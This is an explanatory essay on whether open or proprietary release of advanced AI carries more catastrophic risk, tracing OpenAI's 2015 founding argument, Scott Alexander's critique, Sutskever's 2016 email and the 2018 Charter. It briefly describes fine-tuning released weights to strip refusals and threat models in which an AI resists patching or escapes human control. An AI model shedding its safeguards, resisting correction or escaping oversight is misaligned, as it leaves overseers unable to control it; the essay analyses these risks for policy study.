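# Open or proprietary development of advanced AI: which carries more catastrophic risk, and what OpenAI's founders argued

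## What "open" and "proprietary" mean, and which catastrophes are in question

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) let anyone download and alter their models, while others keep the models on their own computers and sell access. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have argued since about 2015 over which practice is more dangerous. Advocates of sharing worry that secrecy would leave a very powerful technology with one company or government, and they expect outsiders to catch mistakes that insiders miss. Advocates of restriction worry that sharing would give the same technology to terrorists and careless rivals, with no way to take it back. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders favored sharing, but it now keeps its most capable models private.

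The argument is hard to follow partly because "open" covers several decisions that a developer can make separately. A laboratory can publish its safety methods but keep its code secret, or give away a finished model without explaining how it built it.

### What a developer can publish or withhold

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) lists six things a developer can be open about: its source code, its science (algorithms and research insights), its data, its safety techniques, its systems' capabilities and its goals. A developer can be more or less open about each. Bostrom noted that even the most open laboratories of the time stopped well short of full openness, which might include webcams and microphones that let outsiders follow every research conversation and management meeting.

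Of the six, he thought sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it did not give away too much about the other five. He also welcomed openness about goals, values and governance, because it helps projects whose aims many people share and gives rivals less reason to cut corners. He thought openness about capabilities, meaning what a system can do and what its developer expects next, was mixed, because it lets governments and the public prepare but may lead competitors to speed up.

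Bostrom had the most doubts about sharing science and source code, and those doubts depended on timing. Sharing this work early spreads useful techniques with little downside, but sharing it close to the arrival of very advanced AI could leave developers so evenly matched that none could pause for safety work without falling behind. A project might therefore start open and close later, though Bostrom noted that a policy of openness the developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits. He gave no separate verdict on data, but he observed that once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power.

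The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued in *Clopen AI* (2016) that papers and data are safer to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct working code from them. She thought it extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before it had been thoroughly tested. But she thought a developer could usefully publish the part of the code that sets the system's objective and withhold the part that pursues it. Outsiders could then check the objective without being able to build the system.

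Neither list includes weights, which now dominate the dispute. A modern AI model is a large network of simple connected units, and a weight is the number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts these numbers, using enormous quantities of text or images, to improve the model's outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in files that anyone who obtains them can copy.

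Whoever has those files and enough hardware can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples to change its behaviour. Analysts at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Krakovna's worry about releasing everything needed to run an AGI is now mostly a worry about releasing the weights.

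### The steps between secrecy and full release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks the ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control. Whichever form of access a developer chooses, it can also release the model in stages and restrict access to people it has approved.

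**Internal use only** means that nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo as their example, which is an old one because the public has not heard of the models that fit best. Outsiders can judge such a model only by what the developer publishes, and Solaiman warns that developers can cherry-pick the samples they show.

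In **a hosted service**, the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. Users can send it questions through an application, or from other software through a programming interface (an API), but they cannot copy or inspect the weights, or keep using the model once Anthropic withdraws it. Some developers have also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but the altered version stays under the developer's supervision. The developer can watch for misuse, fix faults for everyone at once and cut off a customer.

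Someone using a hosted model does not necessarily know what is producing the answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that turns input into output, possibly using several models and processing before and after. Benchmark scores can be ambiguous in the same way. An index quoted in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) scores another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, as a deployed system with fallbacks, so the score applies to the whole service.

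A developer that hosts its model can keep the weights private, but others can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. *Open and Shut*, an essay on the blog argmin, describes distillation even in Olmo, one of the most open models, built by the research institute Ai2. Ai2 used Alibaba's Qwen to generate some of Olmo's mathematical training data. For harder reasoning, it used worked examples from GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released.

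A developer can give selected outsiders, such as auditors, researchers or partner firms, access that the public does not get. The French company Mistral gives corporate partners early access to a specialised variant of its Large 4 model, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) on the technology site ixbt.com. Researchers call such access "structured access" when it runs through an interface that lets the developer set rules, monitor use and revoke permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the term to the researcher Toby Shevlane.

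The arrangement weakens once the selected users receive the weights themselves, because the developer cannot see whether they share copies. Releasing a model in stages has a similar risk. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

**Downloadable weights.** In October 2026, Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face, a site where people download models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Users may run the model on machines they choose, modify it and build products on it. They need powerful hardware because the model has about 1,050 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time (menow.fr, *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*). Under the licence, a company must reach a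 separate agreement with Mistral before selling access to the model as a service.

Mistral gives up supervision of the model. It reports that the model refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three tests, but a person who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Mistral also warns that the download does not include the protective filters on its hosted service, so anyone running a private copy has to supply their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a developer who has released a model's weights cannot monitor the copies or recall them.

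**Weights with data and code.** In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, the smallest for devices such as smartwatches and the largest with 375 billion parameters. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the release includes the training data, the code, the methods and snapshots of the models taken during training. A researcher with enough computing power can retrace how IFM built the models and reproduce them, which the weights alone would not allow. At this level of openness, users are limited mostly by money and hardware. Ai2 addresses that limit with *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), which presents five fully open models small enough to study on modest computers.

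### Why "open source" is usually the wrong name

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software, where the source is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can read the program, change it and build it again. A model's weights, by contrast, are the output of training, and having them does not reveal what went into it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares open-source code to a complete blueprint and open weights to the finished artifact.

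The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releasing the weights alone does not qualify, because the definition requires the same code and data information even for "open source weights".

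Few prominent models meet the definition. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of training data that the definition requires. Licences are another obstacle. Meta's licences for its Llama models restrict what users may do with them, and Meta published the code for running the models but not for training them.

What counts as fully open is also disputed. In a commentary on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative explains that it requires information about the data but does not always require the data themselves, because very few systems would qualify under a stricter rule. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, as fully open, but Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence limits its use.

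Whether people can download a model's weights matters more for catastrophic risk than what its licence permits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it, and concludes that access to the weights is the more pressing concern. A licence will not deter someone planning mass murder. The misleading name "open source" also does some harm, because it invites people to assume that the safety record of open-source software will carry over to AI models. Programmers can find a faulty line by reading source code, but researchers still understand the inner workings of AI models poorly, even when they have all the weights.

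### The three catastrophes

The dispute is about harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or a permanent seizure of power. Most of the harm people have done with AI so far, such as fraud and fake sexual images, is serious but far smaller in scale.

*Deliberate misuse* means that a person or group uses AI to do enormous harm, for example by getting help with a biological weapon or an attack on the computers that run essential services. Bengio and colleagues define *loss of control*, which needs no malicious user, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Seizure of power* means that a company, faction or government uses AI under its control to take power and make itself impossible to remove. Bostrom similarly divided the long-term difficulty into a "control problem", how to make AI do what its designers intend, and a "political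 problem", how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good.

Seizure of power also differs from market concentration, which comes up in many discussions of open models. When CSET weighed the distribution of power, it meant power within the AI industry. A dominant company might find it easier to seize power beyond the industry, but a large market share falls far short of permanent rule.

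The same act of openness can reduce some of these dangers and increase others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models distribute power and make safety research easier, but also that users can tamper with them. The table shows which way the usual arguments point.

| Act of openness | Deliberate misuse | Loss of control | Seizure of power |
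|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety techniques | Little direct effect | Lowers it: every developer can adopt them | Little direct effect |
| Publishing science and code close to advanced AI | Raises it: more groups can build such systems | Raises it if rivals rush; lowers it if outsiders find flaws | Lowers it: no developer alone knows the method |
| Releasing weights | Raises it: users can remove safeguards | Lowers it through outside study; raises it because nobody can recall a faulty model | Lowers it: many people hold the model |
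| Disclosing capabilities and plans | Little direct effect | Lowers it by giving time to prepare; raises it if rivals speed up | Lowers it if outsiders impose checks; raises it if a government takes over the project for its own ends |

These entries are arguments, and some of the effects could be the opposite of those listed. Bostrom himself described a case in which publishing science makes a seizure of power more likely. If the world already has ample computing power and lacks only one last idea, and everything else is public, a very small group could supply that idea and win, whereas a closed field would have favoured large organisations. Even someone who accepts every entry must still decide how much weight to give each column, and CSET observed that people facing this sort of uncertainty tend to focus on whichever risk or benefit they already care about most.

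### Who sees the research, who uses the product, who owns the developer

Much of the public argument treats three independent questions as one: who may see the research, who may use the product, and who owns the developer. When Bostrom was writing, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, so their research was largely public while shareholders owned the firms. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell access to their models widely but, CNA reports, do not disclose the data or techniques behind them. Mistral gives away the weights of Large 4 but raised $3.3 billion from investors in September 2026 at a valuation of $24 billion. K2 Horizon comes from a research institute, and its release is part of the United Arab Emirates' push to become a global centre for AI.

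A model is proprietary if its developer keeps the weights private. The word is also confusing because it sounds like a statement about ownership, and a nonprofit or a government can keep weights private just as a company can. Who owns the developer matters most for the risk of a seizure of power, since owners may decide what the AI is for. It matters much less for misuse once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can use them without the owner's permission.

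## OpenAI's founding argument of 2015 and the first objections to it

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced a nonprofit laboratory that would have no shareholders and would encourage its researchers to publish. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, co-chaired it. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other donors pledged $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

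They never wrote their reasoning down as a formal argument. Parts of it are in the announcement and parts in an interview that Musk and Altman gave the technology journalist Steven Levy the same month. Other parts are in private emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and through OpenAI's own posts about it. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will develop advanced AI whether or not anyone tries to stop them.
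2. Nobody can predict when human-level AI will come, so a trustworthy laboratory should exist beforehand.
3. Without such a laboratory, one profit-seeking company, probably Google, would control it.
4. If many people have AI, together they can restrain one bad actor. If a single AI is far stronger than everything else, nobody can restrain it or its owner.
5. A laboratory that owes nobody a financial return can put a good outcome for everyone first.

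The founders concluded that a nonprofit should try to be among the leaders in AI and should spread the technology widely.

### The support for each premise

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages. Whether AI can be stopped matters because founding another AI laboratory makes sense as a safety measure only if somebody else would otherwise build the same thing. Even then, a new competitor may make everyone hurry, a possibility Altman did not raise in the email.

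Brockman and Sutskever (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, supported the claim about timing with the history of the field. Researchers once thought that building a machine able to play chess would teach them how to build human-level intelligence, but the solution was much narrower than they had hoped. Then deep learning, which researchers had explored for decades, suddenly began to beat other methods at recognising images and speech. These surprises went in opposite directions, so they are good evidence that forecasts of AI are unreliable, but not of whether human-level AI will come early or late. Brockman and Sutskever also expected researchers to keep "whittling away" at the limits of narrow systems, which suggests gradual progress. The arrival date could be unpredictable whether progress is gradual or sudden, but the founders' plan works much better if it is gradual.

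Their fear of Google is well documented. Altman told Levy that everyone would be able to use OpenAI's AI, instead of "say, just Google". In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that it would be very bad news if DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that the whole story of OpenAI went back to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, calling him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours his own species over machines. Musk was testifying in his own lawsuit a decade later, so this is weaker evidence than the 2015 emails, but both indicate that the founders feared Google.

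It is harder to say whether the fear was justified. Google had strong competitors in 2015, including Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. Several companies now build leading models, but OpenAI is one of them, so nobody knows what Google would have done without it.

Levy pressed the founders hardest on the claim that many users would restrain one another. He asked whether they would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used OpenAI's work. Musk said they had debated the question "quite a bit". Altman answered that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as the good majority of people together contain the few who are not. But he said nothing could counteract a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else" if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

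The argument holds only if the AIs are similarly strong, defending is not much harder than attacking, and the AIs are independent of one another. Brockman acknowledged the need for similar strength in March 2016, when he wrote, in a draft answer for a fact-checker at Wired, of many agents "with about the same capabilities" keeping one bad actor in check. The founders' plan made independence less likely. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) includes an account of their early dinners, apparently from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. The founders preferred many independent AI systems to a few under big corporations, because the many could check each other. Musk wanted OpenAI to be open so that lots of people could build on its source code. But systems built on the same code may share the same faults. If the original would behave dangerously in some situation, its copies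 might well do so too, and then they would be no use as a check.

The founders said the least about why a nonprofit would behave better. Altman told Levy that a company like Google had to enrich its shareholders, while OpenAI could do what its founders thought best for humanity. Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, an interview with founding member Andrej Karpathy, observed that giving up financial gain let OpenAI take "sky-high moral grounds". Having no shareholders removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI had to compete for money and staff from the first day, and such competition can push a nonprofit to hurry just as it pushes a company. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk told Brockman that OpenAI had to get the best people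 in the world or it would "get whipped by Deepmind".

### What OpenAI promised to share

In the announcement, as the Future of Life Institute reprinted it that day, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later, and so did Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*. The page on OpenAI's own website, OpenAI (2015), is still dated 11 December 2015, but a copy from June 2026 omits "safely" and reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". This removes the exception that allowed OpenAI to withhold something dangerous.

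The evidence does not establish when the wording changed, so it does not show that OpenAI quietly deleted a caution years later. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated the day of the launch, already has the shorter version. So does Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a 17 December essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander that also preserves long extracts from Levy's interview. Both writers may have trimmed the phrase, and the Kurzweil Library's writer certainly edited the passage, joining pieces of separate sentences with an ellipsis. Alternatively, OpenAI may have had two versions in circulation within its first week.

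The drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December do not contain the word either. Musk wanted to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", and Altman's revision kept the phrase almost unchanged. Judging by these copies, somebody added the condition about safety in the last three days before the launch.

In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to make open source and which to keep back, and Musk agreed. In October, according to The Verge Today's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, Altman suggested that he and Musk start a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. On 20 November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the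 rule.

OpenAI's public statements differed in how much they promised. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Higginbotham (2015), reporting the launch for Fortune, wrote that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Altman promised as much in the Levy interview, saying that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." He expected that the work might surpass human intelligence, and said it would be open source even so. About three weeks earlier, he had described bylaws meant to prevent that kind of unconditional release. People who later accused OpenAI of breaking its founding promise usually had in mind something like Altman's version, which went much further than the written announcement.

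### Alexander's reply

Alexander thought the founders were guarding against the smaller danger. He opened with a parable about rich and powerful people in the 1920s who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from Model T parts, but that destroys the hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. They send the instructions to every household, and within a week nobody is left alive.

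Alexander also thought Levy and the founders were wrong to worry about who would use a superhuman AI, because they assumed that someone could use it at all. He expected that nobody would have the first superintelligence under control, so if Dr. Evil turned out to, he advised people to "cry tears of joy and declare victory". His own argument was about carelessness and has three premises.

Alexander began with the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or months. His example starts lower, with an AI that is as intelligent as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. He gave two reasons to take this seriously. First, evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens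 of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons, so a small difference in intelligence may have enormous effects. Second, some of the limits on human intelligence look trivial and don't apply to computers, such as the size of head that can pass through a birth canal. Once researchers found the basic principles, Alexander suggested, they might reach superintelligence by simulating ten times as many neurons.

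These comparisons make a fast takeoff conceivable, but they do not show that it is likely. Humans went from spears to nuclear weapons partly by accumulating knowledge over thousands of generations, so the speed of that change reflects more than the effect of a slightly better brain.

Alexander's second premise was that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Programs rarely do what their programmers want the first time. Engineers had refined Google Maps for years, with tens of millions of people effectively testing it every day, and it still sometimes told drivers to go off a cliff. Google can patch a map program, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being patched. Understanding what its makers had intended would not make it pursue the same goal. Tests on a system as intelligent as a cow would also reveal little about a superhuman one, which has many more ways to cause trouble.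 A developer who wants a safe AI therefore needs time for testing that a careless developer can skip.

From this Alexander concluded that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how fast everyone goes. On Slate Star Codex he imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. In a fair race Dr. Amoral wins. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to spend some of it on testing. But if Dr. Good publishes as he goes, he has no lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run the AI on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing.

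The three premises depend on one another. If takeoff is slow, Dr. Amoral's faulty AI will be one of many with similar strength, and people will have time to respond. If safe AI is no harder to build, Dr. Good has no extra testing to do and loses nothing by publishing. The table shows what Alexander expected in each combination.

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Sharing stops one owner from gaining too much power | People have time to adjust many similar AIs until they cooperate |
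| **Fast takeoff** | Sharing gives Dr. Evil the research | A careless developer runs the shared code before anyone has made it safe |

Most of his essay compares the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right cell. He wrote one sentence about the top-right cell, where I expect the most disagreement today.

Alexander assumed that a slow takeoff would leave people enough time to solve the control problem during it. If it did not, sharing might help outsiders find the faults in AI systems, or it might spread faulty systems that could not be recalled. He did not say which he expected.

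Alexander asked what the founders were so afraid of, and found none of the possible dangers bad enough to justify open research. Microsoft once seemed about to take over the internet with Windows, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the poor would probably get AI too, if not the best version. A government could break up or regulate a company that grew too powerful. An AI might help its owner overpower the government before it could react, but that would require a fast takeoff, in which case nobody should be giving the research to people who would misuse it. Even if Google did take over the world, Alexander thought this would not be nearly as bad as human extinction.

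This is the weakest part of the essay. Windows never gave Microsoft an army or a police force, so its decline is little evidence of whether people could remove a ruler who had both. Alexander also relied on the government to stop anyone from seizing power, and did not consider that the government might seize power itself. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction will give the founders' worry much more weight than he did.

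Alexander's argument also depends on Dr. Good being ahead, which he doubted by the end of the essay. People in the field had given him the impression that several careless teams were rushing forward faster than anyone had expected. If so, Dr. Good has little to gain from secrecy, because his rivals do not need his plans. Alexander wondered whether OpenAI was an "act of desperation", a gamble that openness would attract enough academics and programmers to put a careful team in front. He hoped its leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. He could not have known that Altman had described one to Musk four weeks earlier.

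### Sutskever's email of January 2016

The essay reached OpenAI's leadership through a competitor. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email warning that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. The sender linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. A text copy posted by sdan (2024) shows that OpenAI hid the sender's name when it released the email in 2024, but Internal Tech Emails (2026) identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

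Allowing for the difference in time zones, Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within minutes. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later, and Musk answered "Yup" five minutes after that. Hassabis assumed that Musk had already seen the essay, and Sutskever may have seen it too, so the emails may not be how either of them first came across it. Hassabis was not a neutral critic, but DeepMind stood to gain from reading OpenAI's research for free, so his advice was not obviously self-serving, unless he hoped that a less open OpenAI would attract fewer recruits.

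Sutskever accurately summarised the argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He did not dispute any step or say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. He wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy for the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

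This kept the founders' goal but removed much of their argument for it. Altman had told Levy that many people with AI could restrain one bad actor. That argument requires people to have the AI itself, because they cannot use benefits such as cheap medicine or a share of the profits to restrain anyone, least of all the laboratory that controls the AI. On an early mission page, written when it had 60 research and engineering staff, OpenAI made the narrower promise to distribute the *benefits* of AGI as widely and evenly as possible. It also kept some of the older language, and in 2026 still described the safer future as one where "power is broadly distributed".

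Sutskever's plan also required OpenAI to know when it was getting close to human-level AI. Yet he and Brockman had written three weeks earlier that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. If takeoff is fast, a laboratory might publish the decisive result while believing it had years left. Outsiders also had no reason to count on OpenAI's openness lasting, a point Bostrom made about any openness that a developer can reverse.

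The founders' idealism was partly advertising, as the remark about recruitment suggests. On 8 December Musk had told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." But they expressed the same fear of concentrated power in private, when they weren't recruiting anyone. In June 2015 Altman had described individual empowerment to Musk as the version of the future "that seems the safest". The founders seem to have sincerely wanted to spread AI's power or benefits, and to have seen publishing research partly as a way to hire the people who could build it.

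They also did not mean to keep the change of plan secret. In the answers he drafted for Wired that March, Brockman wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) cited the email and his reply, "Yup", to argue that he had always understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The main text of that post quotes Sutskever up to the words about not sharing the science and omits the remark about recruitment that follows. OpenAI is right that Musk knew and accepted that the laboratory might become less open. But his reply is not evidence that he accepted anything about ownership or profit, because Sutskever had not mentioned either. The exchange is also no answer to members of the public who had read Altman's promise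 in the interview and could not read the email.

### What computing power changed

In August 2026 Alexander explained, in a note to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, why he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan. They "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet", he wrote. Compute means computing power, and scaling means improving a model by using more compute and data. The critics had imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, so that anyone who obtained it could become a leading developer. Alexander now finds open models less frightening, because people can use them but cannot improve on them, and he describes himself as neutral about whether to allow them.

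Scott Alexander was a little hard on his younger self, because the early objections did mention hardware. His 2015 essay gave the fictional Dr. Amoral a supercomputer, Sutskever's unscrupulous developer had an overwhelming amount of hardware, and Krakovna wrote that anyone with enough computational power could run a published AGI. But they missed how few people would have enough. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later released, Sutskever told Musk that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", though he allowed that computers might also be too slow. If ideas are scarce and hardware is easy to get, a laboratory that publishes its ideas gives others nearly everything they need to build the AI, but if hardware is the expensive part, most readers can do little with those ideas. By early 2017 OpenAI had concluded that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power, costing billions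 of dollars a year.

This weakens Alexander's argument most where it concerns the careless individual, who cannot train a leading model from a published paper. A careless company with enough money still can, so the race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral remains a problem, though with fewer competitors. In an email that Musk forwarded to Sutskever and Brockman in February 2018, a writer whose name OpenAI removed went further, arguing that a published advance is "inert" without scale, and that Google could copy anything OpenAI published and use it immediately at a scale OpenAI could not afford. On this view, open research mainly helps whoever already has the most computers.

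The need for expensive hardware also weakens the founders' argument. Altman expected many AIs of similar strength, but publishing the recipe does not give a student and Google similar AIs. The cost also undermines the claim that a nonprofit can ignore financial returns, because it has to raise billions of dollars. The fear that one company would control AI becomes somewhat more plausible, since expensive hardware favours large companies. Popular Science had noted at the launch that companies with "huge computing infrastructures", such as Google and Facebook, already dominated the field. Because few people could afford the hardware to use it, OpenAI's published research would probably be less dangerous than Alexander feared, but also less empowering than Altman hoped.

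A fast takeoff is somewhat less plausible if each tenfold increase in computing power requires new chips and power stations. It remains possible, because AI systems might find ways to get much more out of existing hardware. Events since 2015 cannot settle the question, because the premise concerns what happens after AI reaches roughly human level. The cost of computing does not weaken the claim that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Alexander still holds that view, and he wrote in 2026 that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning to make its goals match what people intend.

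His reassurance also applies better to published research than to published weights, because someone who downloads weights gets the result of expensive training without paying for it. Alexander's claim that users cannot improve on an open model is too strong. They can fine-tune it, though they probably cannot make it the world's most capable model. But if a released model were already capable enough to escape human control, Dr. Amoral would only have to run it, much as Alexander described in 2015.

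Alexander answers this in Astral Codex Ten by saying that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. He argues that if the closed models are aligned, they can warn people about the danger and help them prepare before an open model catches up, though he concedes that nobody yet knows how to align them.

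## The 2018 Charter and OpenAI's turn away from publishing

By 2018 OpenAI's leaders knew they would need billions of dollars, and they had agreed in private to share less of their science as AI advanced. That April they made much of this public in a Charter about a page long. In it, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and said it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. The word "open" appears in the Charter only as part of the company's name.

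### The argument in four parts

In the Charter's section on "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI kept the founders' fear of concentrated power but offered a different protection against it. In 2015 Altman had expected many people with their own AI to restrain one another. OpenAI now promised to use "any influence we obtain" over the deployment of AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". This protection depends on how OpenAI behaves once it has that influence. OpenAI said it owed its "primary fiduciary duty", a duty to put another's interests before its own, to humanity. It named nobody who could enforce such a broad duty. It also expected to need substantial resources, and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, but not to eliminate them.

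The Charter's section on "long-term safety" comes close to accepting Alexander's 2015 objection. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to doing safety research, getting other developers to adopt the results, and dropping out of the race under certain conditions.

The Charter's "technical leadership" premise is that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI did not explain why, but the likely reasons are that governments and rivals listen more to people who build leading systems, and that researchers can study some dangers only in the models that have them. Neither the Charter nor Altman's first email to Musk mentions that adding a competitor may make everyone hurry.

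The Charter covers publishing under "cooperative orientation". In 2018 OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Bostrom had recommended much the same division a year earlier. It was also roughly the plan in Sutskever's email of January 2016, without his remark about recruitment. OpenAI did not mention competition as a reason to publish less. It also did not say who would decide that a result was too dangerous to share, although Altman had once proposed a Safety Board for that purpose.

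### The promise to stop competing

The Charter's most unusual commitment is that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

Suppose two careful developers are near AGI. Each would like to spend another year on testing, but each fears that the other will finish first. If the one behind drops out to help the leader, the leader can take the extra year and gains the other's researchers and computers. OpenAI should be willing to do this if it cares only that AGI turns out well, not who builds it. The promise does not slow down a careless developer such as Alexander's Dr. Amoral, because OpenAI would not assist him, but it might help the careful developers stay ahead of him.

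OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 20% chance, the promise would clearly apply. If the chances were 60% and 55%, which is possible because both projects could succeed, it would be hard to tell whether the promise applied. The two would be about equally likely to finish first, and OpenAI could reasonably claim that the rival was not ahead. The trigger is therefore least clear in close races, when developers feel the most pressure to skip safety work and the promise would do the most good.

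OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or say who would estimate the chances. Assisting could range from lending a few safety researchers to handing over every computer. To stop competing might mean ending all work on more capable models, or only leaving the race to AGI while still selling products.

Whether AGI has arrived is itself open to dispute. The newsletter post Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) notes that the Charter still defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But in September 2026, at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought "we're there". If he is right, no rival can reach AGI before OpenAI, so the promise no longer applies. Otherwise, OpenAI's own president cannot reliably tell when AGI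 has arrived, and forecasting it two years ahead is harder still.

The promise would also be very hard to enforce. OpenAI itself judges the rival's chances and character. Its founders started the laboratory because they distrusted the leading developer of the time, and they could easily find the next one insufficiently careful. No rival signed the Charter, and its trigger is only an example of what an agreement might contain.

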